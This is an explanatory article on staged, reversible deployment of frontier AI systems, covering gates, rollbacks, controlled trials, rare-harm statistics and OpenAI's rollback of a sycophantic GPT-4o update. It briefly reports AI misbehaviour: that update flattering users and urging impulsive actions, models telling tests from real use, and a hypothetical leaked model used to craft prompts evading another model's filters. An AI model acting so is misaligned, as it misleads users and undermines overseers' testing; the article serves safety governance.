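# Staged, reversible deployment of frontier AI systems and who should run the trials

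## What does it mean to deploy an AI system in stages?

In a staged deployment, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system first gives it to a few people, or gives it few powers, and widens access only if the results allow. A *stage* is a period with defined users, powers and safeguards. A *gate* is the decision between stages to widen, maintain or narrow access, or to withdraw the system. People who agree on this process may still disagree about whether a central authority or the many companies that build the systems should run the stages.

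The debate is mostly about *frontier AI systems*, each of which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, and distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Staging has to cover the whole system, because a model with a browser and permission to run code can do damage that the same model in a bare chat window cannot.

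A developer's control over a stage depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on servers under its provider's control. Users reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, and the provider can change or end their access. With *open weights*, the provider publishes the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone can then copy and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman also gives an example of how easily a model can move from one level to another. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

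The first people to use a new system are usually the staff of the company that built it. *Internal deployment* means use inside the company, before or without public release, and it counts as a stage even when outsiders don't hear of it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist inside companies first, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know very little about what happens with these systems.

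### What a stage can limit

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists staged deployment as an access control, alongside identity checks, tiers of access and limits on what a model may access.

A developer can stage a deployment by limiting who has access to the system. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order: a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring, then verified commercial customers, then academics with credentials, and eventually the public. The developer can also limit what the system may do, including which tools it uses, how autonomously it acts and which sensitive subjects it handles. For example, the developer can confine it to a sealed environment with little or no network access, or require a person to approve code before it runs. The developer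 can separately tighten or loosen safeguards such as filters, trained refusals and human review. It may loosen them for people it has checked, such as medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens for vaccine work. A standing scheme of this kind is called a *trusted-access programme*. Finally, the developer can cap the amount of use by limiting requests or the time the system may work unattended.

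An invented case shows the settings at work. A company called Alder has built a coding agent, a system that plans, writes and runs software with little supervision, and releases it like this:

| Stage | Who has access | What the agent may do | Safeguards | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal, 4 weeks | 200 Alder engineers | Edit copies of Alder's code, with no internet | Staff read one session in ten | 1,000 tasks a day in all |
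| 2. Partner preview, 8 weeks | 30 software firms and 5 security-testing firms | Propose changes to real code; a person approves each one | Staff still read a sample; a filter blocks requests for attack code, except from the testing firms | 50 tasks a day per firm |
| 3. Business release, 8 weeks | 400 paying firms | Change low-risk code without approval; visit approved websites | Same filter; automatic monitoring replaces reading by staff | 500 tasks a day per firm, two hours per task |
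| 4. General release | Anyone with an account | As in stage 3, plus the open internet if the user agrees | Stricter filter for the public; testing firms keep the looser one | Ordinary paid limits |

The settings do not have to change together. Between stages 3 and 4, Alder admits far more people while tightening the filter. Between stages 2 and 3, it changes all four columns at once, which is convenient for Alder but makes it harder to work out later why something went wrong. If complaints about broken software triple in stage 3, the cause could be less skilled customers, an agent with more freedom, less supervision or simply higher volume.

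Older writing uses "staged release" in another sense. The phrase became established in 2019, when OpenAI published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 before the full one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this was meant to gain time for risk analysis and let findings from the small versions guide decisions about the large ones. OpenAI could not take back weights it had published, so it controlled little beyond the pace of release. According to *Staged release*, an undated forum post, the term lost its precise definition once developers began to offer their strongest models only through an API. It can now mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or releasing the full model with some features switched off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) sensibly distinguishes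 two practices: hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights, and gradually widening access to a hosted model. The term now usually refers to giving more users access to a single model over time.

### Gates and rollbacks

Software engineers have written gates down as formal rules. *AgentAssay* (2026), which concerns automated tests of AI agents, defines a gate as a function of two inputs: the verdicts *V* from a set of test scenarios, and the coverage *C*, a measure of how much the tests exercised. With a minimum coverage *C*<sub>min</sub> chosen in advance, the function is

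- deploy, if the test suite passes and *C* ≥ *C*<sub>min</sub>;
- block, if the suite fails;
- send to a person, if the result is inconclusive or *C* < *C*<sub>min</sub>.

Most decisions at gates between public stages will probably fall under the rule's third line, because eight weeks of customer use seldom produce a clear pass or failure. The rule is still a useful model because it requires whoever sets the gate to say beforehand what counts as a pass and how much testing is enough.

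Problems can also appear partway through a stage. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives a monitoring system four possible responses after a new component goes live: continue, restrict, escalate, or roll back. A *rollback* returns users to an earlier version or removes access altogether. Milder responses include demoting the component to a test environment or confining it to lower-risk work. Alder could require approval for the agent's code changes and change nothing else.

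*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "canary" stage, in which a new version runs with limited traffic and permissions before anyone commits to it, and warns that restoring the old configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside the system. Alder may be able to put last month's agent back within an hour, but if this month's agent has sent a customer's passwords to a stranger, restoring the old one won't retrieve them. *Reversibility* therefore has to cover both the release and its effects.

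### Previews and controlled trials

Stage 2 will give Alder plenty of experience. Suppose the 30 partner firms report that they fix bugs a third faster than a year ago. The agent may not be the reason. Firms that volunteer for previews tend to be keen on new tools and may have been speeding up anyway, and some will have hired people. And if nobody chose bug-fixing time as the measure in advance, it may just be the figure that looked best.

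A *controlled trial* is a stage that compares outcomes for those who got the system with outcomes for a similar group that did not. Alder could turn stage 3 into one. If 800 firms applied, it could draw lots for 400 places, make the others wait eight weeks, and specify its measures before the start, such as days to fix a reported bug and security flaws found in finished code. The lottery would split keen and sluggish firms roughly evenly between the two groups, so a large difference at the end would be hard to explain except by the agent. Uplift studies do something similar on a smaller scale, comparing how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

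*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations deciding which AI projects to expand, ranks evidence from lowest to highest as benchmarks and task tests, pilots and usage data, controlled comparisons, and economic gains that have shown up in the accounts. It also calls for separate gates for risk and value, and a project must pass both at the scale proposed for the next step. In Stage 2, Alder learned something about 30 firms. Drawing lots does not settle whether a result holds for other people, places, times or versions of the system, which is the question of *external validity*.

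Even without a comparison group, a monitored preview is good at revealing sudden, traceable failures, such as the agent wiping a partner's server. Slow or spread-out effects, like engineers gradually ceasing to check the agent's work, are much easier to miss or misread without a comparison group.

### Operating, judging and deciding

The question of who should run the trials covers three jobs. Someone has to operate the trial, which means admitting the users, running the servers and keeping the logs. Someone also has to judge the results, and someone has to decide at the gate whether the system moves to the next stage. In the simplest version of the Alder story, the company does all three, and people outside it learn the outcome from a blog post.

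Different organizations can run a stage, evaluate it and decide what happens next, so a government's powers depend on which of these jobs it takes. Alder might run stage 2 while an *independent evaluator*, a body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests, examines the logs and reports on whether the filter for attack code worked. A government agency could then decide whether stage 3 may begin. Alternatively, a government could run stage 3 itself by giving the agent to half of its own software teams, publish the comparison for anyone to judge, and leave the decision on general release to Alder.

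Proposals and practice differ on who controls access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts its own scheme, in which regulators administer the tiers of access, with earlier ones in which each developer decides about its own interface. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch*, relaying a story from The Information, reports that OpenAI was to offer a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 model while government officials approved customers one by one.

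An evaluator who is formally separate from the operator may still depend on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research on early audits that were called "external" although the developer had picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might have been able to block publication of bad results. The paper also reports a dispute over how much assessors should see. Outside testers who can only send requests and read answers will miss risks, but developers with secrets to protect worry about giving them deeper access. Alder's evaluator also has limited access and can judge only what Alder chose to log.

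### Reasons and costs

The most obvious reason to deploy in stages is to limit early harm. If a hosted system has a serious flaw, fewer people encounter it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* adds that the provider can update or shut down every copy with little disruption when it has a small, known set of customers.

Staging also produces information that a laboratory cannot. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, recommends limited, experimental deployments to study a frontier model's impacts before full release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) proposes giving access to outside auditors and "red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, before the public. The case for staging has grown stronger because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use,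 so pre-release tests can miss a dangerous ability.

The third reason is that staging gives defenders time to prepare. In 2019 OpenAI published sample text from models it had not yet released, partly to help others build detectors for machine-written prose. Similarly, Alder's five security-testing firms could use stage 2 to find and fix flaws in widely used software before the same agent is available to attackers.

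*Staged release* argues that staging is nearly superfluous for a developer that tests well, leaves a safety margin, builds robust safeguards and monitors use, and that small advances hardly need to be introduced gradually. The post makes exceptions for developers that do those things badly, which seemed to include all developers when it was written, and for models close to dangerous abilities. Some models now fall under the second exception. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By the post's own reasoning, staging has become more worthwhile since it was written.

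Staged deployment still has drawbacks. Alder's customers wait 20 weeks for general release, and even that is fast, since Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's effects takes several weeks, months and sometimes years. Access is unequal in the meantime, because thirty firms picked by Alder get the system two months before the next group. Solaiman counts this among the ways gated release concentrates power, since the organisation that controls access keeps making the critical decisions about who gets what.

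People inside the company have the longest head start. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a developer uses its best system to automate its own research, pulls further ahead, and has less and less reason to share the system with outsiders. They expect a growing number of the most capable systems to serve only their makers, possibly for the systems' entire working lives. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is prolonging an internal stage out of caution or to gain an advantage.

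## How much can one stage teach before the next begins?

A developer that announces beforehand what a stage is for, and what would end it, gives outsiders a way to tell caution from delay. The plan for a stage needs a stated question, a measure of harm and one of benefit, a comparison group, a size, a duration and a stopping rule. For stage 3 of the coding agent built by Alder, the invented company, it might look like this:

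| Part of the plan | Alder's choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent speed up bug-fixing without adding security flaws to finished code? |
| Benefit | Average days to fix a reported bug |
| Harm | Security flaws per 1,000 code changes, counted by reviewers who don't know which firms had the agent; any leak of passwords or customer data |
| Comparison group | Firms that lost the draw and must wait eight weeks |
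| Size | 400 firms with the agent, 400 without |
| Duration | Eight weeks of use, then four months of checks on the code written in that time |
| Stopping rule | Pause at once after a leak traced to the agent; compare the groups at weeks 4 and 8, against thresholds set before the start |

Alder measures harm and benefit together because neither is easy to judge alone. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, point out that it is hard to put a safety problem in context without knowing whether the treatment works. Customers might accept a few extra flaws from an agent that halves repair times, but would be unlikely to accept them from one that saves no time.

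The size depends on how small an effect Alder wants to detect. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, a paper on how Microsoft releases software, give a rule of thumb for the number *n* needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16σ² / (Δμ)²

Here μ is the average of the measure in the comparison group, σ is its standard deviation (how much firms differ from one another), and Δ is the smallest proportional change worth detecting. The 16 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm if the system has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ.

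Suppose firms without the agent take 10 days on average to fix a bug, with a standard deviation of 6 days. With 400 firms in each group, Δ is 12%. Alder would probably notice if the agent cut the average to below nine days, but could easily miss a cut to nine and a half. If it had split the 30 partner firms of stage 2 into two groups of 15, it could have reliably detected only a change of 62% or more. Halving Δ takes four times as many firms.

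Running a stage for longer helps only modestly if the same people keep using the system. In the earliest ring of users for Microsoft's Office 365, Xia and colleagues found that a second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change in a crash measure from 10% to about 8%. Some measures, however, require a stage of a minimum length. To learn whether firms are still using the agent a week after they first tried it, Alder has to run the stage for at least two weeks.

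### What a clean record proves

Bugs are common enough to count in both groups, but the most serious harms are so rare that a typical stage will produce none. Observing none still limits how high their rate is likely to be, and the *rule of three* gives an estimate of that limit.

Let *p* be the chance that any one session causes the harm, and treat the sessions as independent. The chance of *n* harmless sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that luck has only a 5% chance:

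(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose 20 of Alder's partner firms run 1,000 sessions each, and no session leaks a password. Then *n* is 20,000 and the bound is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. A single firm might accept that rate. But if general release brought 1.2 billion sessions a week, the same bound would allow up to 180,000 leaks a week. The true number could be zero, but Alder would have no statistical grounds for ruling out 180,000.

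A system with a real problem can easily get through such a stage. If one session in 100,000 leaked a password, Alder would have an 82% chance of seeing no leaks in 20,000 sessions, and general release would then cause about 12,000 leaks a week. A million clean sessions would lower the weekly bound to 3,600, and 100 million would lower it to 36. To lower the bound to one leak a week, Alder would need 3.6 billion clean sessions, as many as general release would produce in three weeks.

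This arithmetic is a reason to widen access in modest steps. After a clean stage of any size, Alder must allow for up to about 3*k* harmful sessions in a next stage *k* times as large. For a tenfold expansion, that is up to about 30. Going straight from 20,000 sessions to 1.2 billion multiplies use by 60,000, which gives the figure of 180,000.

Alder's bound of 1.5 in 10,000 is probably too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical evidence, recommends that when a study reports no cases of a harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied and for how long. If Alder learns of a leak only when its staff read the session, and they read one session in ten, then *n* is 2,000 and the bound is ten times higher. Sessions within a firm also resemble one another. If leaks depend on how a firm stores its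 passwords, Alder has in effect tested only 20 firms, and as many as 14% of all firms could be vulnerable. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drugs. If only 600 of the sessions involved hospital software, the bound for hospitals is one in 200.

### Looking more than once

Few developers wait until the end of a stage to look at the results. A difference between two groups is usually called "significant" at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A single look therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the system has no effect. More looks raise that chance, to 14.2% for five evenly spaced looks and 37.4% for 100, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Five separate experiments would give a higher rate, 23%, than five looks because each look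 reuses the data from earlier ones. Alder's managers could open a dashboard every morning for eight weeks, which would make 56 looks.

Early results are also unstable. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which both groups had the same 30% chance of success. About two-fifths of the way through, with 143 people in each group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.212). A company that stopped at the early result would have announced a benefit that did not exist.

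*Sequential tests* correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the false-alarm rate over the whole trial stays at 5%. Ciolino and colleagues compare three versions for a trial with five looks. Pocock's method requires *p* below about 0.016 every time. Peto's requires *p* below 0.001 at the first four looks and the ordinary 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last look. A newer approach, the alpha-spending function, sets how much of the 5% researchers may use up as data come in, so they can move a look by a week or two without invalidating the test.

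Correcting for early looks at the data adds little to the sample a trial needs. In the simulated online experiments in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, four uncorrected looks raised the false-alarm rate above 11%, while O'Brien–Fleming limits kept it near 5%. With one early look, the maximum sample rose only from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the stopping rule. Researchers do have to write the number and timing of looks into the protocol beforehand, which Klim McPherson was already advising trial designers to do in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

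Strict statistical thresholds suit claims of benefit, but the threshold for acting on serious harm should be lower. A mistaken pause would delay Alder by a few days, while a mistaken decision to continue could lose its customers' data. Alder should not wait for *p* < 0.001 before pausing an agent that seems to be leaking passwords. Ciolino and colleagues accept that a trial may suspend enrolment while investigators work out whether the treatment caused the harm. They also recommend that an independent board see the interim comparisons, that the people running the trial not see them, and that the board treat statistical thresholds as guidelines. Without such a board, the people watching Alder's dashboard would also have a product to sell.

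Gates can also produce the opposite error. A stage too small to detect a harm will usually yield a result of "no significant harm", which a company in a hurry may treat as a pass.

### Randomised comparison inside a gradual rollout

Software firms have been combining gradual release with randomised comparison for years. In what Xia and colleagues call a "controlled rollout", a new version passes through successive "rings" of users, and inside each ring the company randomly decides who gets it. The paper recommends roughly this scheme:

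| Ring | Number of users | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood: developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to one week | People use the feature; no bug worsens a reliability measure by more than about 10% |
| Internal: other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to one week | Same limit on reliability; no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders: outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature's own measures improve; reliability and user success do not suffer |
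| Production: the general public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature demonstrably helps, perhaps after a trade-off between measures |

The conditions become more demanding because bigger groups make smaller effects detectable. Microsoft could detect changes of around 3% in reliability among Insiders, and of 0.5% or less in its main success measures in production. Without a comparison group, a company has to compare the weeks before a release with the weeks after, and Xia and colleagues estimate that this reliably detects only changes of 10% or more.

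They then checked the logs of hundreds of controlled rollouts in Microsoft Office in 2018. In the two employee rings, 35% of rollouts significantly changed a reliability measure, and about four-fifths of those changes appeared within three days. In the two outer rings, around 30% of rollouts still changed one, so there was evidently much left to find after the inner rings had finished.

One reason is that early users are unusual. Employees of one company do similar work in similar ways, and outside volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, developers and system administrators. In 2017 the Word team tested a new default view for Android phones that made documents easier to edit. Most Insiders who sent comments said they liked it, but the randomised comparison showed that engagement had risen only among people who edited documents, about 30% of users. Among those who only read them, engagement had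 fallen and quick switches back to another view were up by 13%. The team redesigned the feature. Comments alone would have reflected mostly the views of the keenest users. Even the randomised comparison covered only volunteers, so its results, though sound for them, are less certain for other users.

*Safe Velocity* is in part a company's account of its own method, written by current and former members of Microsoft's experimentation team. Its claim that controlled rollouts work better than ordinary ones rests largely on experience, since the team did not directly compare the two. AI systems are also harder to score than Word. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) observes that it is seldom clear whether a new model is working or broken. It makes some answers better and others worse, so engineers have to judge it over many uses.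 Software can count crashes automatically, but Alder needs skilled reviewers to find security flaws, and they will get through far fewer cases.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that worry directly. Of 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and to leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instruction on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests.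 The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

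The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis, which the researchers added after the fact, estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For a gate, the trial is evidence that these models are unlikely to triple such novices' success, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects.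 Alder could copy the trial's use of intermediate steps by recording how far an agent gets towards a harmful result as well as whether it gets there.

Timing was a problem too. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 partway through the trial, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The last session took place on 22 August 2025. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later, when the newest model in the trial was six months old. A developer with a gate every eight weeks would have passed three gates between the last session and the paper.

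Other researchers have met the same difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), including Hong, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. The median study had 110 participants. One interviewee described a model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted, though its name stayed the same, so people who joined the study late would have tested a different system. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee a fixed version for as long as a study lasts. Interviewees also worried that people in the comparison group would use AI anyway, since a chatbot is easier to get than a trial drug. Hong's team blocked AI sites on participants' devices and on the network, but four people in the comparison group still reported occasional use.

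Users also change over time. One interviewee distinguished how well people can use AI for a task now from how well they will use it a few years after launch, when they have had practice. A trial with novices measures their current ability, although a gate usually depends on what users will be able to do later.

Paskov and colleagues see one easy way to get a comparison group. Companies often release in phases anyway because they can't serve everyone at once, and the people still waiting can be compared with those who have access. This works if server capacity or geography determines who goes first, but not if the company starts with its keenest or most skilled customers.

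### What short stages miss

The rule of three handles rare harms, but a stage can miss delayed harms even when they are common. Suppose the agent leaves security flaws in customers' code, and each flaw takes six months on average to be discovered, with the same chance of discovery every week. Only about one in seven of the flaws created during an eight-week stage would surface before it ended. If none surfaced, the upper bound on the flaw rate would be about seven times higher than the rule of three suggests. Xia and colleagues estimated that a second week in the employee rings would reveal new reliability problems in just 3% of rollouts, but they assumed that effects stay the same size from week to week. Their estimate therefore doesn't apply to harms that build up, such as engineers losing the habit of checking the agent's work. To look for delayed harms, Alder can keep following its early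 users after the gate opens and have a small comparison group wait longer for access.

The rule of three works only if future sessions resemble past ones, but an attacker picks the session most likely to do damage. Alder's vetted partners probably include no criminals, and a criminal who did get in would have good reason to wait for general release, when he would have more targets and less scrutiny. If he used his best trick in stage 2, Alder could block it before the agent reached the public. Alder can therefore learn almost nothing about attackers from twenty thousand sessions without an incident. Its security-testing firms can stand in for attackers, but Paskov and colleagues caution that such proxies have different motives and constraints. One of their interviewees added that finding no uplift along one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift along routes nobody studied.

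Finally, some effects appear only when many firms use the agent. If it habitually writes the same subtle flaw, a release to 30 firms exposes only those 30, but if half the world's software firms use it, one attacker who discovers the flaw can break into all of them in an afternoon. Likewise, a few hundred agents sending bug reports to the volunteers who maintain free software are a nuisance, but a few million could overwhelm them. A lottery between firms would measure these effects poorly because the harm spreads to the comparison group. Firms without the agent depend on the same free software and the same overworked volunteers, so both groups get worse and still look alike. Alder could release the agent to whole industries or countries at a time and compare those, which would capture some of the spillover, but it would then have perhaps a dozen units to compare instead of 800.

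## What can be undone after release, and how should that set the pace?

Because a short stage can miss rare, delayed and widespread harms, Alder will discover some problems only after it has released the agent more widely. How it can respond then depends on how much it can undo. Ending access to the agent is usually easier than repairing the harm the agent has already done.

### Ending access and undoing effects

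Alder can switch off a hosted agent within minutes, for one customer or all of them, if someone notices the problem and the company is willing to act.

Alder would have no such switch for open weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to models that turn out to be dangerous after release, excludes open models because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. OpenAI took an irreversible step and a reversible one in the same week of August 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Two days later it removed several older models from ChatGPT, and it began to reverse that decision the next day.

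Theft can turn a hosted model into something close to an open one. A thief may keep the weights to himself, but Alder cannot switch off his copy and may not know it exists. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one company's model weights leak and people use the leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on a competitor's stronger, hosted model. The competitor considers keeping its vetted customers connected, but decides attackers could hack into their accounts, and shuts the model down for everyone.

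A rival can imitate a hosted model without stealing it, by sending it many requests and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Switching off the original stops further copying, but the rival keeps whatever it has already trained. Alder's daily caps on tasks would at least slow such a rival down.

Some of an agent's actions are much easier to reverse than others. If the agent makes a bad change to a program, the customer can usually restore the previous version. If it deletes a database, recovery depends on the backup. If it leaks a password, the customer may be able to change it before anyone uses it. Alder can make more actions recoverable before release, for example by having the agent archive files for 30 days instead of deleting them. In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule about reversibility to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.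 Under that rule, agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible ones.

Alder can block a user's account or shut down the agent, but it can't erase what the user has already learned. If he learned how to break into a common type of server, the owners of those servers can fix the flaw. There is no equally quick fix for instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

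Once users depend on a model, withdrawing access is still technically possible but disruptive. A software firm that has dismissed half its testers because an AI agent does their work can't quickly rehire them. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), gives the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work.

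### Measures between full access and shutdown

A company that can only choose between leaving a model running and shutting it down will probably hesitate for too long. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set out a range of "deployment corrections". The last column applies them to Alder.

| Type of measure | Examples from *Deployment corrections* | What Alder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain people or groups; keep access only for an approved list | Cut off one firm whose account shows signs of misuse |
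| Restrict frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Return from 500 tasks a day per firm to 50 |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take into account; limit autonomy; stop customers from training it further | Require a person to approve every code change again |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer a narrower model; limit its tools | Bar the agent from hospital software, or from the internet |
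| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut power to its servers; delete it; ban redeployment until an independent review | Remove the agent from all customers |

A company can combine these measures and vary them by user. In another of the paper's invented cases, a developer raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. Customers then build agents that can work for long periods, and a political group uses some of them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer brings back the old limit for everyone except customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services, and lifts it again several months later. It can respond this precisely because it knows which change made the misuse possible and had already drawn up the list of exceptions.

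O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to prepare before an incident by writing their right to restrict access into contracts, arranging fallback systems for customers, and deciding who may order a shutdown. Some measures should take effect automatically, because an AI system can fail faster than people can decide how to respond. Others need a manual trigger, because automatic monitors will miss some problems.

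The paper draws mainly on incident response in cybersecurity. Its two AI precedents for a full shutdown were easy cases because few other products depended on either system yet. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many customers rely on, particularly if those customers would move to a less cautious competitor.

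### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its rollbacks in unusual detail. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

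The update had scored generally well on the standard sets of questions OpenAI uses to check skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI had also compared it with the existing version in an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety tests covered mainly harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

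OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model before launch. A few reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its changed tone. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The cause was hard to see in advance because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The A/B test relied on similar ratings and preferences, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. A larger test with the same measures would probably have given the same favorable result with a narrower margin of error.

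After the launch OpenAI moved fast:

- It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the problem.
- On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

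About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. That is quick for a service of such size, but in that time people could have quarrelled with relatives or made bad decisions on the model's advice. In its two accounts, OpenAI did not estimate how many people did. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

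OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems, such as deception and sycophancy, could block a launch even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of expert judgement. It also planned to add a test phase for volunteers in some cases. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it concluded that no launch is really small.

Detecting a problem usually takes longer than reversing it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week because automatic monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content. A less noticeable mistake lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 the company accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent on difficult questions in its "extended" setting, and it did not restore the old value until 4 February.

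### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI learned that withdrawing a model can itself do harm. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and retired eight older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. The old models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and existing conversations continued with the nearest new equivalent. Developers could still use the old models through the API. VentureBeat reported that Enterprise and Edu customers kept access for another 60 days.

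OpenAI reasonably wanted to spare people a confusing menu and choose a suitable model for each request automatically. But some users had built their work around GPT-4o. Willison reproduced a comment from one who relied on it for creative collaboration, role-play and emotional nuance, and who could not work the same way with GPT-5. Others had become attached to the model's personality.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 8 August that Plus customers could have GPT-4o back. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying customers, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said that suddenly removing models users depended on in their work was a mistake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the level of users' attachment had surprised him (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT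 won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

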